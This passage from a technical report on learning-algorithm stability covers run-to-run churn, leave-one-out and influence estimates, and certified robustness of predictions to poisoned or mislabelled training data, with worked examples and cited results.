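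*Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the theory to algorithms that make random choices. Hardt and colleagues' later bounds are all averages over the random seed. But an aircraft carries one model trained from one seed, and a few seeds can produce very sensitive models even when the average is low. Feldman and Vondrák's high-probability bounds also cover the random choice of seed if the algorithm is γ-stable for nearly all seeds.

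### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was defined to protect the people whose records are in a data set, but it also implies a form of stability, without any assumption about the shape of the loss. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one training point changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. This requires the procedure to be random, and designers usually make it random by adding noise.

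If no outcome becomes more than e^ε times as likely, the expected loss on any example cannot grow by more than the same factor. For a loss between 0 and 1, it therefore changes by at most

e^ε − 1,

the form in which Feldman and Vondrák give the bound for private predictions. For ε = 0.01 this is about 0.01. For ε = 1 it is 1.72, which is useless, though rearranging the same inequality gives the tighter limit 1 − e^−ε, or 0.63.

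A stronger privacy guarantee, meaning a smaller ε, requires more noise. Suppose that replacing one point can move the slope of a regression by at most 0.01. The standard method adds random noise of typical size 0.01/ε to the slope. At ε = 1, the noise is a harmless 0.01, but the stability guarantee is weak. A strong guarantee, such as ε = 0.01, requires noise of typical size 1, which is half the correct slope in the four-point example. With a hundred times as much data, one point would typically move the slope about a hundredth as far, so the same guarantee would need noise of only about 0.01.

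The guarantee also holds only on average over the noise, so a particular draw may still produce a bad model.

### Deep networks and certification

Deep networks violate most of the assumptions behind these proofs. Their loss isn't convex. ReLU units also put kinks in it, so no finite s exists. The usual classification loss has no upper limit M, although engineers can cap it for the analysis. Adversarial training adds more kinks because it uses the highest loss in a neighbourhood of each input.

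The networks themselves can be unstable in the uniform sense, so better proofs would not solve the problem. The network that memorised random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had a gap of about 0.9. The average gap cannot exceed γ, so γ must be about 0.9 or more for that training procedure. Uniform stability covers every training set, so the same γ applies when the labels are correct, even though the gap was then only 0.14. Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on correct ones, which also casts doubt on Hardt and colleagues' suggestion that fast training ensures a small gap. Their theorems still hold, but the networks presumably did not meet the conditions on smoothness and step size.

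Bousquet and colleagues suggest using the leave-one-out error for models that fit their training data perfectly, because a training error of zero gives no information about the true error. This would need a definition of stability that excludes test examples from the training set. They say more work is needed to prove useful stability results for realistic algorithms of this kind.

A test set is usually better than a stability bound for estimating the error of a finished model. The average loss on 400 independent test examples bounds the true error to within 0.076 with 99% confidence. The stability bound needed 10,000 training points and a β of 1/n to give the same margin. The test also needs no assumption about the learning algorithm. EASA took a similar position in 2024. It considers generalisation bounds for large models often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data.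 For its objective on generalisation bounds, it points applicants to bounds from a large test set until sharper ones are available.

Test sets and stability bounds both need independent examples from the conditions in which the model will operate. Neither can reveal systematic labelling errors, because both measure error against the recorded labels.

However, a proven γ limits how different the model could have been with other training data, which a test set cannot show. Proving γ is realistic for components that use penalised regression on a few inputs, such as a simple estimator of how long a bearing will last. An applicant with 100,000 records and a proven γ of 0.00002 could state that any 500 wrong records change the loss on any example by at most 0.01, however wrong they are, as long as their values stay within the range the proof assumes.

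## Measuring learning-algorithm stability by retraining

Engineers cannot prove a useful γ for most deep networks, but they can measure stability by retraining. An applicant picks a kind of perturbation and a rate, such as wrong labels on 1% of the training points. The applicant then makes many perturbed copies of the training set, trains a model on each, and compares the models' predictions on the same inputs.

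### Ways to change the training set

Leave-one-out retraining makes the smallest change to the training data. It drops one point, trains a model, puts the point back and repeats this for every other point. In the four-point example, the four slopes range from 1.957 to 2.036, so the output at x = 4 changes by at most 0.18.

The jackknife uses leave-one-out results to estimate how much the slope would vary across fresh data sets of the same size. It adds up the squared deviations of the four slopes from their mean, multiplies the sum by (n − 1)/n and takes the square root, which gives 0.049. This factor is much larger than the 1/(n − 1) used for an ordinary variance because leave-one-out sets share nearly all their points and so differ far less than fresh data sets would.

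In k-fold resampling, engineers split the data into k parts and train the model k times, leaving out a different part each time. With ten folds, each training run lacks 10% of the data. The bootstrap draws n points with replacement from a training set of n points, so some points appear several times and, in a large data set, about 37% do not appear at all. EASA names k-fold sampling, the bootstrap and the jackknife as ways to estimate the variance of a family of models.

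Resampling shows how much the model depends on which data the developers happened to collect. It adds no errors, because every resampled point comes from the original data. To measure the effect of errors, engineers have to inject noise or wrong labels, preferably at the error rate estimated from an audit of the real labels and at a few higher rates. They should inject both random errors and systematic ones, such as runway outlines that are always slightly too wide, because the two affect a model very differently. They must not add errors to the labels used for scoring.

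### Comparing the models

The spread of overall accuracy is the easiest result to report, but it can hide large differences. Suppose models A and B each classify 950 of 1,000 images correctly:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 900 | 50 |
| A wrong | 50 | 0 |

Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 images, and each mislabels a different 50. Both are 95% accurate, but they disagree on 100 images, or 10%. If they had given the same wrong labels to the same 50 images, they would agree on every image. In general, two models can disagree on a share of inputs as large as the sum of their error rates. Engineers call the share on which they disagree "churn".

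*Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) describes churn as the region between two models' decision boundaries, and proposes comparing the models' outputs before a threshold turns them into labels. With a threshold of 0.5, a score that drops from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as churn, but a much larger drop from 0.99 to 0.51 does not, even though it leaves the image close to getting a different label.

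Churn should also be measured separately for each part of the ODD, with the highest figure reported alongside the average. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) shows that changing only the order of the training data for a single epoch (one pass through the data) can shift a model's accuracy on particular groups while hardly changing its overall performance.

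Churn estimates are imprecise for regions with few test images. If two models disagree on 5 of 50 images taken at dusk, the 95% confidence interval for the true churn at dusk is 3% to 22%. When engineers compare many such regions, the highest estimate is probably too high by chance, so they should check it on new images from the same region.

### Variation when the data stay the same

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) reports 60,000 training runs of a small network on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test set, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best network scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

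Nearly all of this variation came from the limited size of the test set. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of the runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points.

A simple model explains the spread. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and suppose that a mistake on one image doesn't make a run more likely to err on another. The variance of test accuracy is then

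Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)/n².

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the CIFAR-10 networks, and Jordan observed 0.149. He estimates from the excess that the runs' true accuracy varies by only about 0.033 points.

If there are two classes and training is well calibrated (explained below), the variance in accuracy between training runs is about e/(2n), where e is the error rate and n is the number of test images. With an error rate of 5% and 1,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points. A half-point change in the accuracy of an applicant's model after a change to the data is therefore not unusual.

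The seed made almost no difference to overall accuracy, but predictions on single images varied far more. Only 36.2% of the 60,000 networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly.

Jordan also gives a short proof of a result by Jiang and colleagues (2021) that links churn to accuracy. They call a training procedure calibrated if, among the images that 30% of runs label "runway", 30% really show a runway, and likewise for every other class and percentage. On such images, a random run is wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%. The same holds for any other percentage, so expected churn equals the error rate. Neural networks roughly meet this condition in practice, so two runs with 95% accuracy should disagree on about 5% of inputs even when trained on the same data.

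Runs can differ in true accuracy when the inputs no longer resemble the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary validation images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same classes. With that much variation, a set of about 50 runs would be expected to include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than one point.

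Some training procedures are unstable even when the test data resemble the training data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT on a task with 3,668 training examples, 1,000 times each. He estimated that true accuracy varied between runs by 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Picking the best of several runs on a validation set would be worthwhile for the larger model, but for the smaller one it would mostly select runs that scored well by chance.

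D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in other conditions. In their experiments, image classifiers that differed only in the random seed scored similarly on ordinary test images but varied more on corrupted ones. If a component will operate in unusual weather, its run-to-run variation should therefore be measured on images of that weather.

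A related problem is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models give conflicting answers for the same input. Marx, Calmon and Ustun measure it in two ways, both of which compare a chosen model with its equally good rivals. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single rival disagrees with the chosen model, and ambiguity is the share on which at least one rival does. If each of 20 rivals disagrees with the chosen model on a different 1% of inputs, discrepancy is 1% and ambiguity is 20%. Ambiguity can rise but not fall as engineers train more rivals, so an ambiguity figure is hard to interpret without the number of rivals used to calculate it.

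### Separating the data from chance

The seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the data, and researchers disagree about which matters more. Jordan cites Fort and colleagues (2019) and Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), who found a larger effect from the initial weights, and Bouthillier and colleagues (2021), who found the reverse. Summers and Dinneen (2021) offer an explanation. They found that changing a single bit in the starting parameters produces as much churn as changing the whole seed. Jordan reproduced this, though the result depended on the length of training.

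Fixing the seed is therefore not enough to isolate the effect of the data. Removing a training point slightly changes the training run, and in such a sensitive process any small change may cause the full amount of churn, regardless of what the point contained. A useful control is to keep the data the same, change one bit of one starting weight, and retrain.

Averaging over many seeds works better. The following figures are invented, for a two-class model and one copy of the training set with wrong labels added:

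| Models compared | Average churn |
|---|---|
| Clean data, same seed | 0.0% |
| Clean data, different seeds | 5.0% |
| Wrong labels, different seeds | 5.4% |
| Clean data against wrong labels, different seeds | 5.8% |

The test in the first row checks whether the varying order of additions on parallel hardware also changes the result of training. Engineers can often switch this variation off, but doing so usually slows training.

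The next two rows show how much churn the seed causes on each version of the data. Their average is 5.2%, so the wrong labels account for 0.6 points of the 5.8% in the last row. This excess is an exact measure of how far the wrong labels shift the share of runs that choose a given label. Suppose 90% of runs on clean data label an image "runway", and 70% of runs on the wrong labels do. Two runs from different groups disagree with probability 0.34. Two runs from the same group disagree with probability 0.18 for clean data and 0.42 for the wrong labels, which averages 0.30. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point shift from 90% to 70%. An excess of 0.6 points therefore means a typical shift of about 8 points.

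For a model that outputs a number, engineers can use variances to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed. Suppose they make 20 perturbed copies of the data and train a model on each copy with 10 different seeds. At some input, the outputs of models trained on the same copy have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the average outputs for the 20 copies have a standard deviation of 0.15 metres. The seeds alone would give those averages a standard deviation of 0.3/√10, or about 0.095 metres. Subtracting the variances leaves 0.0225 − 0.009 = 0.0135, so the changes to the data account for a standard deviation of about 0.12 metres.

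### Removing one person from the data

In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) trained a baseline network on each of five data sets, then up to 100 more networks per data set, each with one randomly chosen training point left out. They kept the seed, initial weights and hardware behaviour fixed. They counted an input as affected if at least one removal changed its predicted label.

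About 7% of inputs were affected in a set of German credit records and about 10% in a set of US census records. For a network that matches photographs of faces, the figure was about 77%, from 50 removals. That experiment still paired the faces at random during training, which may have caused part of the effect.

These shares are similar to ambiguity and would rise with more removals. Single removals changed fewer labels. For example, removing one 39-year-old service worker from the census data changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the data set. One of these predictions was for a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a degree, whom the original network had placed in the higher income group with a confidence of 0.87.

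Black and Fredrikson found no apparent connection between the two people, which would make sense if removing one from the training data mostly acted as a small, arbitrary disturbance to training. The cause hardly matters for the woman, since her result depended on something irrelevant either way. But an engineer deciding which data points to re-examine needs to know whether the result changed because of what the removed point contained or because of the disturbance.

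More training data did not reliably reduce the share of affected inputs. Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with 60,000 training examples, had about the same share as the German credit data, which had 800. A smaller generalisation gap did not reliably reduce the share either. The gap was about 3 points for the census data and about 25 points for German credit, but more inputs were affected in the census data.

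### Estimating the effect of a point without retraining

Complete leave-one-out retraining on a million examples takes a million and one trainings. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), variation between runs raises that number, because estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes a number of trainings proportional to 1/σ². Suppose models trained with different random seeds split evenly between two labels for an image, and removing one training example shifts the split by one percentage point. Measuring that shift with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 20,000 trainings with the example and 20,000 without it.

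Influence functions, which go back to Cook and Weisberg (1980), need only one trained model. They work out how fast the parameters would move if the point's weight in the training loss fell slightly, and extrapolate to a weight of zero. The estimated change in the parameters is

H⁻¹gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on point i and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The gradient shows which way the point was pulling the parameters, and H shows how strongly the rest of the data resists. Multiplying the result by the gradient of a prediction gives the change in that prediction. Other versions estimate the change in the loss, as *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) notes. Changes in predictions are more useful for studying churn, and changes in loss for comparison with γ.

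In the four-point example, H⁻¹gᵢ equals −xᵢ(yᵢ − 1.99xᵢ)/30:

| Removed point | Slope after retraining | Slope estimated by influence function |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.1) | 1.986 | 1.986 |
| (2, 3.9) | 1.996 | 1.995 |
| (3, 6.2) | 1.957 | 1.967 |
| (4, 7.8) | 2.036 | 2.011 |

The estimate is very accurate for the first point, but for the last point it is less than half of the true change. In least squares, the true change equals the estimate divided by one minus the point's leverage, and the last point has a leverage of 0.53. Influence functions therefore underestimate the effect of the most influential points.

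For a neural network with 1.65 million parameters, H has 2.7 trillion entries, so engineers have to approximate it. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) proposes a faster approximation, and treats leaving out k points at once in the same way as leaving out one. The theory assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the new minimum is close by, but retraining a network from scratch may produce very different parameters.

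Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Bae and colleagues (2022) attributed much of the mismatch to comparing the estimates with retraining from scratch. In their analysis, influence functions predict fairly well how a model changes if training continues from its existing parameters without a given training point, with a penalty that keeps the parameters from moving far. These predictions are useful for finding suspicious labels, but they don't show how different a newly trained model would be.

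Later data-attribution methods deal with this in different ways. Datamodels, by Ilyas and colleagues (2022), still require training many models, each on a random subset of the data. For each test input, a linear formula then predicts the output from which points are in the subset, so the same trained models can be used to estimate the effect of every point. *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* instead uses an idealised network of infinite width, for which a formula gives the effect of leaving out a point. The results agreed with how predictions changed when deep networks were actually retrained without the point, and took less than a hundredth of the computing time.

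A sensible compromise is to rank the training points by such estimates, remove the highest-ranked ones, and retrain with many seeds. If the predictions change no more than they do after removing randomly chosen points, the ranking has failed for that network.

### Averaging several models

Averaging the outputs of m models trained with different seeds divides the variance due to the seed by m. If the outputs of single models have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres across seeds, averages of nine models have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. For labels, a majority vote takes the place of the average. On images that 60% of runs label "runway", two single models disagree 48% of the time. The majority votes of two separate groups of 11 models disagree about 37% of the time, and those of two groups of 101 models disagree about 4% of the time.

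Ensembling often raises accuracy too. Jordan trained networks without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and shifting training images. The networks averaged 87.5% accuracy, while a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%. Augmentation also reduces variation between runs. Networks trained with augmentation on only a fifth of the data also reached 87.5%, but with 3.5 times less variance between runs than those trained without it.

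Averaging over seeds does not reduce the effect of the training data, because every model learns from the same data, including its errors. Bagging trains each model on its own bootstrap sample, which reduces the influence of any single point because about 37% of the models are trained without it. It does not remove systematic labelling errors, since every sample contains them. The aircraft also has to run every model in the ensemble on every input, unless engineers train a single model to imitate the ensemble.

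### What a finite number of retrainings can establish

*Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) examines what retraining can prove about a learning algorithm without assuming anything about how it works or where the data come from. It defines an algorithm as (ε, δ)-stable if removing one random training point changes the prediction for a random new input by more than ε with probability at most δ.

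The obvious test is to collect a fresh data set, train with and without one point, compare the two predictions on one new input, and repeat. As with test runs without a failure, 59 pairs without a large change rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. But with 10,000 points per training set, the test needs 590,000 labelled examples, and an algorithm with a true rate of 1% would fail it 45% of the time.

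Reusing the data does not solve this problem. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, proved limits on such tests, and Luo and Barber extended them to data with finitely many possible values and to limited computing power. Suppose labels are real numbers and the applicant has only enough labelled data for one training set. Any test that wrongly passes unstable algorithms at most 5% of the time will then pass a perfectly stable one at most 5.3% of the time, which is barely better than passing 5% of algorithms at random. The same limit applies to bootstrap tests, because an algorithm may behave well on every value the test tries and badly on one it has not tried.

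An applicant can avoid this limit by making a narrower claim about one training set and one way of perturbing it. The applicant can then draw as many random perturbations and seeds as computing time allows. If 59 pairs of models, each with its own seed and random set of wrong labels, all stay within the tolerance, the applicant can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such perturbations exceed it. If 3 of 100 pairs exceed it, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.6% to 8.5%.

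Estimates of spread are also imprecise. If ten retrainings give accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.10 to 0.27 points, assuming accuracies follow a normal distribution. The worst of the ten accuracies is not a lower bound either, because the next run has a one in eleven chance of being worse.

Random perturbations are also a poor way to find the worst case. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose which 100 of a million training points to mislabel, so a few hundred retrainings are very unlikely to include the most harmful choice.

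## Guarantees that a prediction survives changes to the training set

A few hundred retrainings can't cover 10⁴⁴² ways of choosing the wrong labels, but a proof sometimes can. The usual certificate concerns a single input x and a number r, the certified radius. It guarantees that no change of at most r training points alters the prediction for x:

A(S′)(x) = A(S)(x) for every S′ that differs from S in at most r points.

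Unlike uniform stability, the certificate covers only the developers' actual training set S and one input x, so a proof can succeed for a deep network even when its γ is too large to be useful.

Proving that a prediction survives changes to the training set is harder than proving that it survives changes to an input. A changed training point alters the weights at the first training step that uses it, and the altered weights affect every later step, including those on clean points. The proof has to cover all of these steps as well as the final prediction. It also has to deal with products of unknown weights and unknown values, whereas the weights are known when a verifier checks a trained network against input changes.

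Trying every possible data set is also infeasible. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) gives the example of 1,000 training points, of which up to 10 may be malicious. Removing the malicious points could leave any of about 10²³ data sets.

Some researchers change the learning algorithm to make it easy to prove that a prediction survives changes to the training set, while others keep the algorithm and calculate bounds on what it could have produced from a changed training set.

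### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, make the proof almost trivial by letting each training point influence only one of many models. Their algorithm, DPA, has three steps:

1. Apply a fixed formula (a hash function) to each training point to get a whole number, divide it by k, and use the remainder to assign the point to one of k parts.
2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed random seed and the points in a fixed order.
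3. For a new input, run all k models and return the label with the most votes, with a fixed rule for ties.

Suppose 25 models, each trained on a separate part of the training set, vote 17 to 8 that an image shows a runway. Inserting or deleting one training point changes only one part, so it can switch at most one vote and reduce the lead of 9 by at most 2. The prediction therefore survives any four insertions or deletions, which leave the vote at 13 to 12 at worst, but a fifth could reverse it. In general, the number of changes a prediction is guaranteed to survive, called the radius, is half the lead, rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the lead if the tie rule favours the runner-up.

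Replacing a point means deleting it and inserting another, possibly in a different part. Each replacement can therefore change two votes, so with the lead of 9 the prediction is guaranteed to survive only two replacements. Levine and Feizi also count a relabelled point as two changes, because the hash may depend on the label. If the hash ignores the label, a relabelled point stays in its part and can change only one vote, so the prediction survives four such changes.

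Each training point's assignment to a part must not depend on the other points. If the developers assigned points to the parts in rotation, inserting one point at the start would move every later point to another part and could change every vote.

Levine and Feizi's second method, SS-DPA, covers only wrong labels. It assumes that nobody has changed the images, so it can safely sort them and divide them into parts. It can also learn visual features from all the images without their labels, so each model needs only the labels in its own part to learn which features belong to which class. The table shows some of the results. At the median radius, half of the test images have a prediction that is both correct and certified.

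| Data set | What may change | Models | Accuracy on clean data | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (60,000 images) | Any points | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| | Any points | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| | Labels | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs (50,000) | Any points | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| | Any points | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| | Labels | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| | Labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
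| German traffic signs (39,209) | Any points | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| | Labels | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

Using more models allows a larger lead in votes, but each model has less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on a fiftieth of the images is right 56% of the time on average, and one trained on a 250th is right only 35% of the time. With 250 models, the votes are so scattered that the median radius is 5, compared with 9 for 50 models.

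If only labels may change, the models keep most of their accuracy because they share features learned from all the images. With 50 models, the median radius is 25, the largest possible with 50 votes, so all 50 must have made the same prediction for at least half of the test images.

Training takes fairly little compute because each model trains on so little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and the 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours. Operation takes more compute because every input has to pass through every model.

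Several later methods vary the scheme. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents *Finite Aggregation*, which uses each training point to train several models. A changed point can therefore change several votes, but there are more votes in total. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also lists bagging, whose guarantees hold only with high probability.

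There may not be much room to improve these guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs n examples to learn a task, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If that is true, DPA and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the most data-efficient learner. The radii on hard tasks would then be small mostly because those tasks take many examples to learn.

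When a task is easy, predictions can survive many wrong labels. On the digits 1 and 7, a specialised form of SS-DPA classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and all of those predictions survive up to 5,952 wrong labels out of 13,007. The two digits are presumably easy to tell apart without labels, so labels are needed only to show which group is which digit.

### Smoothing over training labels

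Randomised smoothing over inputs runs one model on many noisy copies of an input. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) adds the noise to the training labels instead. Its classifier gives the prediction that would win a vote among models trained with each label randomly flipped with a fixed probability q.

Suppose there are two classes, q is 40%, and 90% of the models trained on noisy labels predict "runway" for some image. For any one recorded label that might be wrong, the noisy version agrees with it in 60% of the training runs and differs in 40%. In the worst case, all models in the first group and three quarters of those in the second predict "runway" (60% + 30% = 90%). If the recorded label changes, the groups swap sizes, so the share that predicts "runway" falls to 40% + 45% = 85% and the prediction stays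 the same.

If q is only 10%, the 90% could all be runs where the noisy label agrees with the recorded one. Changing the recorded label could then reduce the share from 90% to 10%, so the prediction is not guaranteed to survive. More noise strengthens the guarantee but leaves the models less to learn from.

Carrying out this method literally would require training a large number of models. Rosenfeld and colleagues restrict it to linear classifiers, for which they can calculate the outcome of the vote without training each model. The classifiers use features that a neural network learned from the unlabelled images.

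According to Levine and Feizi, the smoothed classifier's median certified radius on CIFAR-10 is 175 wrong labels, compared with 392 for SS-DPA. On MNIST, the smoothed classifier is right less than 60% of the time even with clean labels, and at 200 wrong labels most test images have no certificate for the correct class.

### Linear models and decision trees

Voting and smoothing both replace the original model with a different one. For linear regression this isn't necessary, because the exact effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. In the four-point example, the output at x = 3 is

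0.1y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.3y₃ + 0.4y₄ = 5.97.

If up to two labels may each be wrong by up to 0.5, the output can change most when the errors are in the two labels with the largest weights. Those errors can change it by at most 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.35 in either direction, so its exact range is 5.62 to 6.32.

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) apply this method to real data in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*. They use "dataset multiplicity" to mean that several plausible versions of a data set lead to different predictions. They label the two classes −1 and 1 and classify by the sign of the output. A prediction is robust if no permitted choice of wrong labels can change the sign. The table gives the share of robust predictions for models tuned for the best accuracy.

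| Share of labels that may be wrong | Mortgage approval | Income above $50,000 | Digits 1 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| 1% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 84.4% |
| 2% | 33.7% | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| 3% | 16.2% | 12.1% | 38.8% |
| 6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 7.0% |

Because the ranges are exact, every prediction that fails the test would change under some choice of wrong labels. For almost half of the people in the income data, relabelling a well-chosen 1% of the training examples would reverse the prediction.

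Knowing which labels could be wrong can greatly increase the share of predictions that are robust. No prediction is robust if any 12% of the income labels may be wrong, but over 60% are robust if the only possible errors are white people wrongly recorded as having a high income. Engineers could narrow a robustness claim in the same way if an audit had found labelling errors only in images taken at dusk. A stronger ridge penalty also makes more predictions robust, but somewhat reduces accuracy.

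Decision trees are less simple because changing the data set can change the tree's structure. A tree classifies an input through a series of yes/no questions about it. The learning algorithm picks the questions one at a time, choosing whichever best separates the classes. Drews and colleagues built a tool, Antidote, that certifies predictions against up to n malicious points that someone may have added to the training set, but it does not cover relabelled points.

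In one example, the training set has 13 points, each white or black, and the decision tree has a single question. Nine points go to the left branch, seven white and two black, so the tree labels any new input that goes left as white. If up to two of the 13 points are malicious, the clean data set could be any of the 92 sets left by removing zero, one or two points. The same question remains a best choice for all of them. The share of white points on the left ranges from 5/7, if two white points are removed, to 7/7, if both black points are removed. Because the share is always above one half, the label is white in all 92 cases, and this can be shown without training 92 trees.

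Antidote does the same for longer series of questions. It follows only the branches the input could take, and tracks which training points reach each question and how many of them might be malicious. Drews and colleagues tested it on trees with one to four questions in a row. For the digits 1 and 7, a tree with two questions in a row classified 97.6% of the test images correctly. Antidote proved that 38 of 100 test predictions would survive up to 64 malicious points, or 0.5% of the training set, and took about 800 seconds for each.

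Proofs get much slower as trees get deeper. On a black-and-white version of the digits, again with 64 malicious points, the average time rose from 0.3 seconds for trees one question deep to 933 seconds for trees four questions deep. At a depth of three questions, a faster version of the analysis took 0.7 seconds on average, but proved only 15 predictions stable, compared with 52 for the slower version.

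### Following gradient descent

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for neural networks that keeps an interval for every parameter throughout training, much as interval bound propagation keeps an interval for every unit of a trained network. At each step, the method calculates the lowest and highest gradient that each training point could produce, given the current intervals. It then widens the intervals to allow for corruption of the n most harmful points in the batch. The final intervals contain every model that training could have produced. If all of these models give x the same label, that prediction is certified.

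The intervals can quickly become much too wide. In the four-point example, gradient descent starts with a slope w of 0 and uses a step size of 0.02. With the correct labels, each step replaces w with 0.7w + 0.597, and w approaches 1.99. If one label may be wrong by up to 0.5, each step can also raise or lower w by up to 0.02. The true range of possible slopes stays narrower than 0.14, because each step shrinks earlier differences by 30%.

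The interval method does not capture this shrinking. To keep the bound valid, it combines the highest slope with the gradient for the lowest slope, as if w could have two values at once. An interval of width d therefore grows to 1.3d + 0.04 at each step, when the correct width would be 0.7d + 0.04. The width is 1.7 after 10 steps and 25 after 20.

Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Bad points have less weight in a large batch. The guarantees allow for n bad points in each batch, so the total number in the data set may be much larger. The method can also handle points that an attacker replaces with anything, but only if training clips the gradients.

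Their most realistic tests concern fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on new data. One network had learned to recognise abnormal eye scans without seeing any cases of drusen, a type of deposit in the eye. It had two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units, and only the dense part continued training, on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong, equal to 20% of the drusen scans. A second test fine-tuned PilotNet, which predicts steering angles from a car's camera, on a video with difficult lighting. This made PilotNet more accurate on the new video, but the bounds on its error widened as more steering angles in the training data could be wrong, and widened much faster if each angle could be further off.

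Computing the bounds usually makes training take less than twice as long. In a comparison on MNIST with wrong labels, the bounds were never better than those of DPA, though DPA needed 3,000 models. The interval method has the advantage of covering the single network the developers trained, without changing how they train it.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the framework, adds tighter bounds from mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. It also covers the removal of training points, which is relevant if people can demand that a company delete their data.

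### Exact certificates for networks

Exact methods find the worst permitted change, so they also give an answer when interval bounds are inconclusive. So far they work only on very small problems.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that an infinitely wide neural network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The paper writes the conditions that define a trained support vector machine as equations and inequalities, and combines them with the choice of wrong labels in one mixed-integer linear program. The program's solution is the worst choice of wrong labels. For a network of finite width the result is approximate, but the error shrinks as the network gets wider.

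Each labelled training point adds three yes/no variables to the program, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The experiments therefore used only 10 or 20 labelled points per class. Most of the experiments tested graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, such as citations between papers. On a two-class version of the citation data set Cora-ML, where one of the 20 labels could be wrong, the best graph network had a certified accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 22.7% for a network that ignored the citations.

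These figures, like Levine and Feizi's, treat each prediction separately, as if an attacker could choose new wrong labels for every test input. In reality, all inputs share one training set, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated how many of 50 test predictions a single choice of wrong labels could change. With four wrong labels out of 20, they could not certify any prediction individually, because for each one, some choice of four labels changed it. But in each of the graph networks they compared, any single choice would leave over 40% of the predictions unchanged. Separate certificates can therefore greatly overstate how many predictions would change at once.

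*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) uses an inexact method in order to handle far larger graphs and more classes. The method divides the labels into parts, as DPA does. On the small Cora-ML task, its certified accuracy is close to that of the exact method with 5% wrong labels and higher with 10%. It can be higher because the two methods certify different models.

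*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) presents exact certificates for ordinary gradient descent without assuming infinite width. It puts the changes to the data, every training step and the final prediction into a single optimisation problem. The formulation allows for neural networks, but the paper's exact results are for small, linear models. Each certificate also applies to only one random seed and one order of the data.

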